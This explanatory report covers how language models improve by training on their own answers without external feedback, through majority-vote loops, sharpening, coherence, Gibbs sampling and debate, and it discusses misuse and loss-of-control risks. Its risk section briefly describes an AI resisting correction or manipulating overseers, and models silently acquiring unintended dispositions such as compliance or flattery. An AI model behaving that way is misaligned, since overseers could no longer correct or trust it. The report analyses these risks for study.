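# Risks of language models improving themselves without external feedback

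## What it means for a model to improve without external feedback

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text, and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers usually improve these models with outside help, such as answers written by people, human ratings, or checks of whether a program runs or crashes. Since 2022, researchers have also built methods that train a model on its own answers without this help, so nothing outside the model marks the answers right or wrong. These methods can still raise the model's accuracy on mathematics and reasoning tests.

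In the simplest version, a model trains in a loop on answers it has generated itself. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a set of questions without the answers. In one example, a family at a restaurant orders a 10 dollar appetizer and four main courses at 20 dollars each, then tips 20% of the total, and the model has to work out how much they spend. The model writes out its reasoning several times, choosing words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Two attempts give 108 dollars. Another calculates the tip on the main courses alone, leaves the appetizer off the bill, and gives 96. Without checking an answer key, the procedure keeps the two attempts that gave the majority answer, 108, discards the other, and trains the model to reproduce the ones it kept.

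The real experiment used 32 attempts per question. It raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, from 74.4% to 82.1%. Both figures are for answers chosen by majority vote at test time.

Huang and colleagues sampled once and trained once. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated these steps, so that after every update the model again answers, votes and trains. For each question, the model produces 64 answers and trains on 32 of them. An answer scores 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the competition problems of AIME 2024. It had trained on those same problems without their solutions, and its scores on other mathematics benchmarks also rose.

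### External feedback

*Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, most of it written by people. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of example answers, which the model learns to imitate. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers instead of imitating examples, some procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. Huang and colleagues used fine-tuning, while Zuo and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the vote as the reward.

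*External feedback* means any training signal from outside the model, including human labels, a stronger model's answers, the results of running code, the output of a proof checker, and real-world outcomes. *Feedback-free self-improvement* is training or search that raises a model's performance using only the model and unlabelled questions.

"Feedback-free" means that no new information about which answers are right arrives while the training loop runs. It does not describe the model's entire history. People wrote the questions that PaLM trained on and the handful of worked examples at the top of each prompt that showed the model how to reason. Huang and colleagues also tried replacing these examples with ones the model wrote itself. Accuracy on GSM8K then reached 74.2%, against 70.1% for plain voting without human examples or extra training. So the human examples help, but the loop can run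 without them. Every version of the loop still depends on pretraining. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the supervision in these methods is already in the pretrained model. On their account, the loop is unsupervised, while the whole pipeline, pretraining included, is semi-supervised.

The lack of such information matters most when a model is consistently wrong. Agreement among a model's attempts is a fair guide to correctness on average. In the GSM8K data of Huang and colleagues, answers were correct more often when a larger share of attempts agreed on them. But *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a majority vote can fail. In a small sample, the answer the model favours most may lose by chance, and extra attempts fix that.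 Or the favoured answer may be false, and then extra attempts make the vote more likely to pick it.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability $1/2 - \gamma$. Over $m$ independent attempts (an odd number, so that there are no ties), the wrong answer wins a majority vote with probability at least $1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. For a model that is right 40% of the time, that is at least 86% with 99 attempts and at least 98% with 201. Inside the loop, this error looks like a solid consensus. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can, in general, identify this kind of error without external supervision, and they design their method to reduce only the sampling error. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same weakness in experiments, where training on self-agreement starts well but models can end up optimising consistency instead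 of correctness.

### Where the signal comes from

A majority vote is only one way to score answers without a key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options by the source of the reward. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are given for answers that a procedure can check.) The paper calls a reward intrinsic if it comes from the model's own outputs or probabilities, and external if it comes from a body of text or from a computation such as running a program. Majority votes are intrinsic rewards, as is the model's confidence, the only reward used in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). The paper's example of a reward from computation is the system in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which sets itself coding tasks.

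Their scheme leaves out general-purpose methods in which a model grades free-form answers. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) cover those in *J-Zero*, and Qiu and colleagues cover debate and coherence. The table compares the signals with each other and with human labels.

| Signal | What earns an answer a high score | What remains external | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common final answer among many attempts | The questions, and a rule for extracting and comparing final answers | Zuo and colleagues |
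| The model's confidence | Next-word probabilities that concentrate on few options instead of spreading evenly | The questions | *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* |
| Model as judge | A good grade from a judge model | Often the starting questions; also the judge, if it is a different model | Chu and colleagues |
| Debate between copies | Winning an argument against another copy before a judge | The questions; also the judge, if a person or a different model decides | Qiu and colleagues |
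| Coherence across answers | Belonging to a set of answers that the model rates as jointly probable | The questions | Qiu and colleagues |
| Self-set tasks with a code executor | Matching what the program returns when it runs | The executor, which screens the tasks and checks the answers | Zhao and colleagues |
| Human labels | Matching an answer that a person supplied | The questions and the correct answers | Zhao and colleagues |

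Voting needs a rule for deciding when two answers match, which limits where it works. Solutions to an equation can be matched by their final number, but two essays are almost never the same, so there are no matching answers to count.

The literature also uses the word "self" for methods that receive external feedback. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human involvement. They explicitly allow teacher models, verifiers and reward models, as long as the loop is automatic once it starts. Similarly, He and colleagues count a method as unsupervised if its rewards need no human effort, which includes rewards from compilers and proof checkers. These definitions are reasonable for studying the cost of human labour, but they are wrong for studying what happens without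 external feedback, because many of the systems they cover still receive it.

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2025) uses a dataset's answer key in a procedure it describes as improvement "without reliance on external signals". The procedure first fine-tunes the model on the dataset's correct answers. It then samples new answers from the model to use as training text, and uses the answer key to decide which are right.

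Self-play, in which copies or roles of one model set tasks for each other, argue or compete, can also depend on external feedback. Self-play fine-tuning, an early method that Chu and colleagues describe, compares the model's responses with reference responses from an existing training set. Absolute Zero uses a code executor to check answers. Chu and colleagues describe their own system, J-Zero, as evolving "from zero data". In J-Zero, a Challenger invents tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. The Challenger and the Solver start from the same small Qwen model, but the Judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model from a different model family that another team had trained to score responses. J-Zero later trains its Judge inside the loop, on pairs of answers ranked by how the system produced them. For example, an answer that the system assembled from solved sub-tasks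 ranks above one the Solver gave in a single attempt. This training reduces the role of the outside signal over time, but the system still starts with it.

R-Zero, which both He and colleagues and Chu and colleagues discuss, is an exception among self-play systems because it uses no external feedback. One role proposes problems and gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% sure of its answer. The solver trains on the majority vote over its own attempts, without an executor or separate judge. The label "self-play" is therefore not enough to establish whether a given system uses external feedback.

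Self-verification, where a model checks candidate solutions, is a borderline case. He et al. class it as an external reward because checking is often easier than solving. That is right if a program decides whether a solution is correct. If the model itself decides, the feedback is internal under the definition used here, even if checking is much easier than solving. The distinction matters in practice because a proof checker stays just as reliable when the proofs get harder, while a model's judgment of its own proofs may not.

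### From pseudo-labels to self-play

The idea of training a model on its own outputs is older than large language models. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, treating the network's top guess on each unlabelled image as its true label. With 100 labelled digits, the error rate fell from 21.89% to 16.15%. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits Lee with the first use of the technique in deep learning for vision. In March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues applied self-training to written reasoning in *STaR*. Their model wrote out its reasoning and trained on whatever led to the correct answer. Where it failed, it was given the correct answer as a hint and tried to reason towards it. Both steps need an answer key. The same month, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought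 Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a way to answer questions by sampling several lines of reasoning and voting on the answer, and suggested training on the results as future work. Huang and colleagues did that later in the year, without an answer key. In 2025, self-play removed the need for curated questions too, though Absolute Zero still used a Python executor to check answers.

### The two risks

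*Misuse* is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance to write malware or plan a poisoning. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. According to Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, control requires both that people have practical means to inspect, redirect, interrupt or correct the system, and that the system cooperates with authorised correction instead of resisting it or manipulating its overseers. Misuse can happen even when both conditions are met, because a person can use a fully obedient model to cause harm.

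Removing external feedback could affect both risks. Expert labels are expensive, which makes it harder for anyone, including people who intend harm, to build a more capable model in a specialised field. A method that needs only questions might make this easier. Feedback is also one way developers control what a model learns. If the model's own judgement replaces this feedback, developers may notice later, or not at all, that the model has learned something they did not intend. Improving without external feedback does not necessarily have either effect. A method that only brings out what a model already knows may not help an attacker much, and developers can test a finished model however they trained it.

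The questions are whether removing the outside signal makes misuse or loss of control more likely, and whether explaining how these methods work makes either less likely. Explaining a training method here means describing what it optimises and when it fails, which need not involve looking inside the network. Such an explanation could help developers predict failures, but it could equally help someone build a stronger method. Qiu and colleagues favour publishing, arguing that existing methods have already achieved most of the possible capability gain.

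### Automated AI research is something else

The phrase "self-improving AI" also covers AI systems that do AI research, writing training code, running experiments and helping build their successors. People who discuss *recursive self-improvement* usually mean this. Pu and colleagues reserve the term for a system that improves at its tasks, revises the way it learns, and also revises and reuses the procedure that makes those revisions. The loop of Huang and colleagues falls far short of this standard, because it changes only the model's parameters and leaves its sampling rule, voting rule and training procedure unchanged.

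The feedback also differs, since Pu and colleagues illustrate their definition with an agent that has plenty of external feedback. Their coding agent keeps submitting untested patches. In the mildest variant, the agent adds a standing instruction to run tests before it submits. In a stronger one, it changes the rule that selects its training examples to include more corrected mistakes of this kind. In the fully recursive one, it replaces the procedure that adjusts the selection rule with a search over several candidate rules. In every variant, the agent learns how it is doing from test results, and a change stays only if it meets acceptance criteria that the agent did not set.

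The two can overlap. Pu and colleagues' definition allows self-evaluation as one source of feedback, and an automated researcher could run a majority-vote loop as one of its experiments. But each can also occur without the other. A small model can train on its own votes without doing any research, and a research agent can redesign a training pipeline using only measured results. Evidence that coding agents speed up a laboratory's work is therefore weak evidence about what happens to a model that trains on its own votes.

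## How a model can gain accuracy without new information

Training a model on its own answers looks as though it should achieve nothing. A model that has never encountered the melting point of a newly made compound cannot get it by sampling, voting and retraining. Information theory has a general form of this limit, the *data-processing inequality*. Let $W$ be the facts of interest, $X$ the data a model learned from, and $Y$ anything that a computer derives from $X$, with or without added randomness. Then

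$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model derives its answers from what it has learned, so retraining on them adds no information about the world beyond whatever the new questions happen to reveal.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) shows that a model trained on unselected samples of its own output reaches its lowest expected loss by staying exactly as it is. Adding a judge does not help if the judge gives every answer the same score. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) proves this for a model that filters its own programs. The filter multiplies every program's probability by the same number, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one restores the original distribution. Any gain therefore has to come from selection that favours some answers over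 others.

### What a majority vote does to one question

Take a question with two possible answers, and a model that gives the right one with probability $p$. The procedure draws five answers, keeps the majority, and trains the model until it gives each answer as often as the vote would. The majority is right when at least three of the five are right, so the new accuracy is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

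For $p = 0.60$ this comes to 0.68. A second round raises it to 0.81. A model that starts at 0.40 falls by the same amounts, to 0.32 and then 0.19. The last row of the table averages over 100 questions, 70 of which start at 0.60 and 30 at 0.40.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer starts at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Right answer starts at 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
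| Average over the 100 questions | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Average accuracy rises by 16 points in the limit, even though the model receives no information about the right answers. On 70 of the questions, the right answer was already the more probable one, so a majority vote over a very large number of the original model's attempts would have found it. Average accuracy can't rise above the share of such questions. The average also doesn't show that the model now gets the other 30 questions wrong almost every time, with near-total agreement among its attempts.

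He and colleagues prove a general version for reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward. Fully optimising against one vote multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With repeated updates, the probability of the initial winner converges geometrically to 1, whether it is right or wrong. The theorem assumes that the leading answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable. Large samples make the first assumption reasonable. With only five samples and $p = 0.60$, a majority vote is wrong 32% of the time, so an unlucky early vote could lead the model to converge on a wrong answer.

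Their experiments are mostly consistent with this. They trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already gave, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

But the theorem treats each question in isolation, and a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. He and his colleagues also trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set still changed from wrong to right. So training on one question can push the model towards its better-supported answers on another, an effect the table's arithmetic leaves out.

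### Sharpening

The vote is one case of a broader mechanism. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, hypothesize that a model contains "hidden knowledge" that its ordinary answers do not use. In their account, this knowledge exists because a model can score an answer more easily than it can find one. It can quickly compute the probability of a finished answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. Finding the most probable answer is much harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. In the worst case the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance efficiently.

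Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and with "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each complete answer has probability 0.06. After "No" it gives a single continuation 90% of the time, so that complete answer has probability 0.36. Picking the most probable word at each step (*greedy decoding*) produces a "Yes" answer, even though the most probable complete answer begins with "No". A vote on yes or no would also produce "Yes", so voting and choosing the most probable complete answer can give different results, even though both rely only on the model.

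*Sharpening* is any process that moves a model's probability towards answers it already rates highly. Write $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $r_{\text{self}}$ for a score computed from that model alone, the self-reward. A sharpened model $\hat\pi$ approximately returns the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y \, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x), \qquad r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x).$$

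The paper's theorems use the log-probability on the right as the self-reward, but a vote or the model's own grading also fits the general definition. With the log-probability, a model counts as $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions, it gives the original model's most probable answer with probability at least $1-\delta$. If that answer is unique and $\delta$ is below one half, greedy decoding finds it on those questions. The answer then has more than half of the total probability, and so does each of its opening stretches, so choosing the most probable next word at each step produces the answer.

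Correctness is not part of this definition, so sharpening improves accuracy only if answers with high self-reward also tend to be correct. To test this, Huang, Block and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one, across seven models and six tasks. This beat drawing a single answer for every combination of model and task, but it beat greedy decoding for only some of them. It could do harm when the original model was weak at the task. With GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics, it picked short answers, which are highly probable partly because they are short, but leave out the reasoning the model needs.

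### Two ways to train it in

Searching through 50 answers every time someone asks a question takes a lot of computation. Both families of algorithms in the paper do the search during training, so the finished model immediately gives the kind of answer the search would have selected.

The fine-tuning version takes $n$ questions, draws $N$ answers to each, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and trains the model to imitate the kept answers. This is close to what Huang, Gu and colleagues did with PaLM in 2022, except that they chose answers by vote rather than by probability. On Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, the fine-tuning version raised accuracy over greedy decoding by about 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics and by less than 2% on grade-school problems. Both figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they somewhat overstate the gain.

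The reinforcement-learning version maximises the self-reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution is from the old. The exact solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, every probability is squared and then rescaled, so two answers at 0.60 and 0.40 move to 0.69 and 0.31. With $\beta = 0.25$, the same two answers would move to 0.88 and 0.12. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, all the probability moves to the answer that was most probable at the start.

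### Coverage

A search by sampling can find only what the model sometimes writes. If the most probable answer to a question has probability 1%, then 50 samples miss it about 60% of the time, and 300 samples miss it about 5% of the time. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this difficulty with the *coverage coefficient*

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

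where $y^\star(x)$ is the model's most probable answer to $x$. It is roughly the number of samples needed to see that answer once, averaged over questions.

They prove that, in the worst case, any method that works by sampling answers and reading off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. The fine-tuning version matches this bound up to smaller factors, so no other method of this kind can do much better on the hardest cases. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the distribution of selected answers and that training finds the best fit. The reinforcement-learning version also needs a *margin*, which means the top answer is more probable than every rival by some fixed factor. Without a margin, the two leading answers get nearly the same reward, and training has to be extremely precise to separate them.

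Low coverage does not always stop a closed loop from working. The paper also analyses a form of reinforcement learning that gives a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers. The number of samples this needs depends on how complicated the class of possible models is, rather than on coverage. For one simple class, exploration cuts that number from exponential to polynomial in the number of parameters. Real language models are far more complicated than that class, so the result shows only that such a reduction is possible. Exploration only finds the original model's top answer faster, so if that answer is false, the model will become confident in a falsehood with fewer samples.

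### The generation-verification gap

Log-probability is convenient for proofs, but many practical systems ask the model to grade its answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that shows how much such grading can contribute. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of a model $f$ on a task, for instance its accuracy. Let $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ be the distribution of $f$'s answers after a judge $g$ has scored them and the procedure has given more weight to those with higher scores. The *generation-verification gap* is

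$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If 60% of its attempts at a question are right, and 70% of the attempts it accepts are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. The *relative gap* divides this by the room left for improvement, here 40 points, which gives 25%. Training on the accepted answers should then raise accuracy by about the size of the gap, minus whatever is lost because the model imitates those answers imperfectly. Measuring the gap before training also keeps it separate from gains that have other causes. In their experiments, some models gained more than the gap because fine-tuning taught them the answer format the benchmark required.

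Song and colleagues measured the gap on several model families. On mathematics, it was zero or negative for the smallest models under nearly all grading methods, even though these models solved some of the problems. When models reasoned step by step before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, because stronger models have less left to gain and their remaining errors are harder to spot.

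The task mattered as much as size. On four-by-four sudoku, where checking a grid is far easier than filling one in, Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters had essentially no gap. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering by its own judgement added 17 points. The model must therefore have learned how to check answers, even when checking is easy in principle. On trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the gap stayed below one point at every size, although the largest model answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, and that asking it to verify adds little.

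*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the finding on facts. The researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer, and when they later trained on unrelated facts, they lost recall faster than recognition. So there is a gap between recognising and recalling facts, at least for facts a model has met only a few times. It is less clear that a closed loop can use this gap, because the tests supplied the statements to check, while a self-training model must first generate the right answer itself, which is again the problem of coverage. Recognition also failed when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, as models gave the new answer but still accepted both versions as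 correct.

### Why the gains level off

Each round of training narrows the gap that training depends on. In Song and colleagues' experiments on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The chance that at least one of many attempts was right also fell, possibly because the models were discarding rare correct answers.

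Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling-off with two equations. $U_s$ is the model's average uncertainty about a single answer it writes (the solver), and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the answer it selects from several (the verifier). Both fall at rates that depend on a quantity $E$, which grows with the difference $U_s - U_v$:

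$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad \alpha > \beta \ge 0.$$

Here $\beta$ is a rate, unrelated to the penalty above. The solver's curve falls faster than the verifier's, so the gap between them shrinks, and both curves approach a limit exponentially. If the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.8, and the solver falls twice as fast until the gap closes completely, both end at 0.6. This is better than the verifier's starting level because training improves the verifier too. A wider initial gap leads to a larger total gain.

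Sun and colleagues chose these equations by analogy with potential energy in physics rather than deriving them from how networks learn. The curves closely fit the model's uncertainty over ten rounds of training on Phi-4-mini, but uncertainty also falls when a model becomes confident in a wrong answer.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses many rounds of training in which the reward is always the current model's log-probability. It shows that a single round can fail if the starting model spreads its probability thinly, where failure means that the model gives its own top answer no more than half the time. Over repeated rounds, the influence of this poor start shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that the model's top answer keeps a minimum probability and a clear lead in every round. The result therefore shows only that repetition can overcome a lack of confidence,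 and a model with firm false beliefs counts as a good starting point.

A guarantee that does concern the truth needs an assumption about the truth. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, assume that an ideal model would answer equivalent questions in the same way, and they adjust the real model as little as possible until it does so too. Suppose a model gives an answer probability 0.8 under one wording of a question and 0.4 under another. The closest consistent model, by squared distance, gives 0.6 to both. Whatever the ideal probability $q$ is, the total squared error falls by exactly 0.08, since

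$$(q-0.8)^2 + (q-0.4)^2 = 2(q-0.6)^2 + 0.08.$$

Squared error is certain to fall, but the average probability of the answer remains 0.6. The improvement also depends on someone knowing which questions are equivalent, which is itself information. Qiu and colleagues use a broader notion of coherence, across all of a model's answers, to explain why feedback-free methods work.

### What an outside check changes

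The data-processing inequality ignores how much computation a task takes, which makes it a poor guide to capability in one respect. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out every good chess strategy from the rules. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite AlphaZero, a game-playing system that reached superhuman play starting from the rules alone. They propose a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and show that computation can increase it. When they trained language models to predict the results of simple grid programs, one program's output was trivial to learn and another's was impossible. A third program, almost as short, produced output with structure that the models kept learning as training went on.

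The information limit therefore rules out new facts about the world, but not new skills that follow from what a model already has. AlphaZero is weaker evidence for feedback-free training because the rules of the game determine the winner regardless of what the network predicted, and this report counts that as external feedback.

In the worked example, the model answers one question correctly 40% of the time. If a program that recognises correct answers replaces the vote, five attempts include at least one correct answer 92% of the time, and the model trains only on correct answers. Its accuracy on that question then moves towards 100%, whereas voting would have driven it towards zero. Coverage still matters, since an answer with probability 1% appears in only about 5% of batches of five. But the model's initial preferences no longer limit how accurate it can become, and each improvement brings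 harder problems within reach.

A small amount of outside information may be enough to escape the closed-loop limit. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* models each round as a weighted average of outside correction and the model's existing distribution. If the outside share in round $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, only 1% of the initial error is left after 99 rounds, even though the share shrinks towards zero. If the share is $1/(t+1)^2$, more than half of the initial error always remains. These figures describe a simple mixture, and no one has worked out the equivalent for real systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that purely closed loops degrade, that practical systems do not need to be closed, and that the minimum amount of outside grounding needed is unknown. More outside data does not always help. When Sun and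 colleagues added answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, accuracy rose by one to three points on competition mathematics but hardly changed or fell slightly on grade-school problems.

The closed-loop limit is most reassuring about misuse where progress depends on facts the model never learned and has no easy way to check, such as the outcome of an unpublished laboratory experiment. It is least reassuring in software, where programs are easy to test by running them.

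The theory also doesn't separate a model's skill from its dispositions, which matters for loss of control. The self-reward applies to the whole response, including whether the model refuses a request, flatters the user or admits doubt. Knowing how often a model behaves in a certain way is not enough to predict the outcome. Suppose a model refuses a type of request 60% of the time, in many different wordings, and complies 40% of the time, in nearly identical words. As in the "Yes" and "No" example, the most probable single response would be one that complies, so sharpening on log-probability would make compliance dominant even though it was originally less common.

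## Coherence as the quantity these methods optimise

Sharpening treats each question separately. A sharpened model could be sure that a bridge opened in 1932 when one user asks for the date, and just as sure that it opened in 1937 when another asks how old it is. A score computed one answer at a time would not reflect this contradiction. Qiu and colleagues score all of a model's answers together. They call this score *coherence* and argue that several seemingly different feedback-free methods all raise it.

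### Scoring a whole answer sheet

Take a list of questions and give each exactly one answer. The paper's term for the result is a deterministic policy, but "answer sheet" describes it well enough. If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the answers in order, the coherence of the sheet $\pi$ is

$$\chi(\pi) = \log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \dots + \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to an answer, given its question and the answers already on the sheet. In practice, the earlier questions and answers can be included in the prompt as examples, or the model can be trained on them. No term can be positive, so zero is the best possible score.

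If $P$ obeys the rules of probability, the sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of the whole sheet, and the order of the questions does not affect it. Language models obey these rules only roughly, since shuffling the examples in a prompt changes the next prediction. Qiu and colleagues say it is an open question how large this error gets.

For a single question, coherence is the log-probability used as the self-reward for sharpening. For many questions whose answers carry no information about each other, sharpening each question separately gives the most coherent set of answers. Coherence therefore adds something to sharpening only when one answer changes the probability of another. This version of coherence uses the pretrained model's probabilities to determine which answers bear on each other, so it doesn't need the list of equivalent questions that Mohri and colleagues' narrower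 version requires.

The paper's example asks what sauce someone puts on burgers and what sauce they dip fries in. Suppose the model assigns these joint probabilities:

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

When the questions are taken separately, mayo has a probability of 0.30 for each, below mustard's 0.35 for burgers and ketchup's 0.35 for fries. But mayo on both is the most probable pair. Its coherence is $\log_2 0.30 + \log_2 1 \approx -1.74$. The second term is zero because someone who puts mayo on burgers is certain to dip fries in it too. Mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a coherence of $\log_2 0.35 + \log_2 0.5 \approx -2.51$.

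These numbers are also description lengths. An efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome with probability $p$, so the mayo pair takes 1.74 bits to write down and the other pair 2.51. In general, negative coherence is the number of bits needed to send the answer sheet to someone who already has the pretrained model. A sheet that follows a few rules throughout takes fewer bits than one with a new exception for every question, because its early answers make the later ones predictable. Statisticians have long penalised lengthy descriptions to stop a learner from memorising its data, a practice known as *regularisation*, and Qiu and colleagues present coherence as a penalty of this kind.

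The sauce table also shows a weakness of maximising coherence. If the table exactly describes how people eat, guessing mayo twice gets both questions right for 30% of people, against 17.5% for guessing mustard and ketchup. But each mayo guess is right 30% of the time, while each guess in the other pair is right 35% of the time. Maximising coherence gives the best chance of getting every answer right, but not necessarily the highest average accuracy. It raises average accuracy only if the truth is among the most coherent sets of answers more often than the model's own probabilities imply.

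### Re-answering one question at a time

A hundred questions with ten candidate answers each allow $10^{100}$ possible answer sheets, too many to check, so Qiu and colleagues use *Gibbs sampling*, a standard statistical method. It repeatedly picks a question at random, erases its answer, and draws a new one from the model with all the other answers as context.

With the table above, a sampler that starts from mustard and ketchup can never reach mayo, because every route passes through a pair with probability zero. Mayo becomes reachable if we raise each zero to 0.01 and lower each 0.175 to 0.165 to compensate. Redrawing the burger sauce while the fries sauce is still ketchup then gives mayo about 3% of the time (0.01 out of 0.34). Once that happens, redrawing the fries sauce gives mayo 94% of the time (0.30 out of 0.32), and the sampler tends to stay there. Over a long run, it is on the mayo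 pair 30% of the time, which is that pair's joint probability.

To favour coherent sheets more strongly, the algorithm raises each probability to a power $k$ and rescales before drawing. With $k = 4$, the long-run share of the mayo pair rises to 73%, but the chance of that first switch to mayo falls from 3% to about seven in a million. The convergence theorem covers only an infinitely long run. In a finite run, a large $k$ can keep the sampler stuck near its starting point. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using a moderate $k$ and stopping early.

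If the context is supplied through fine-tuning, every redraw requires training a separate model, which is far too slow. A faster variant holds a random share of the answers fixed as context and redraws all the others at once. Each round starts from the original model, whereas Zuo and colleagues' loop keeps updating the same model. Qiu and colleagues warn that training a model repeatedly on its own output usually ends in *model collapse*, a loss of quality or diversity.

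### Debate and bootstrapping

In the form of debate the paper analyses, one copy of a model argues for a proposition, another argues against it, and each rewrites its argument in reply to the other's. Qiu and colleagues say this exactly matches Gibbs sampling with two questions, "Why is this correct?" and "Why is this incorrect?"

It is exact if the copies take turns. In the paper's pseudocode, both copies instead reply at the same moment, each to the other's previous argument, so two arguments from the same round are not replies to each other. The paper treats this difference as harmless, but in the modified sauce table, a sampler that worked this way would produce the mayo pair about 10% of the time ($0.32 \times 0.32$) instead of 30%. Pairing each argument with the one that answers it corrects this.

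The more serious limit is that the procedure produces two well-matched arguments but no verdict. A person or model still has to decide which side is right, and the equivalence with coherence does not cover that step. The equivalence alone therefore can't explain why debate leads to more accurate answers.

*Simple bootstrapping* means answering the questions in a random order, keeping all earlier answers in the prompt and never revising them. At $k = 1$ this draws from the same distribution as Gibbs sampling. Near $k = 1$, the difference between the two is at most proportional to $|k-1|$ if the model's predictions stabilise as the context grows. But $k = 1$ gives coherent sheets no extra weight, and the guarantee weakens as $k$ moves away from 1. In the sauce example, a bootstrap that always takes the most likely answer never starts with mayo, and it can't later revise its first answer.

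### Internal coherence maximisation

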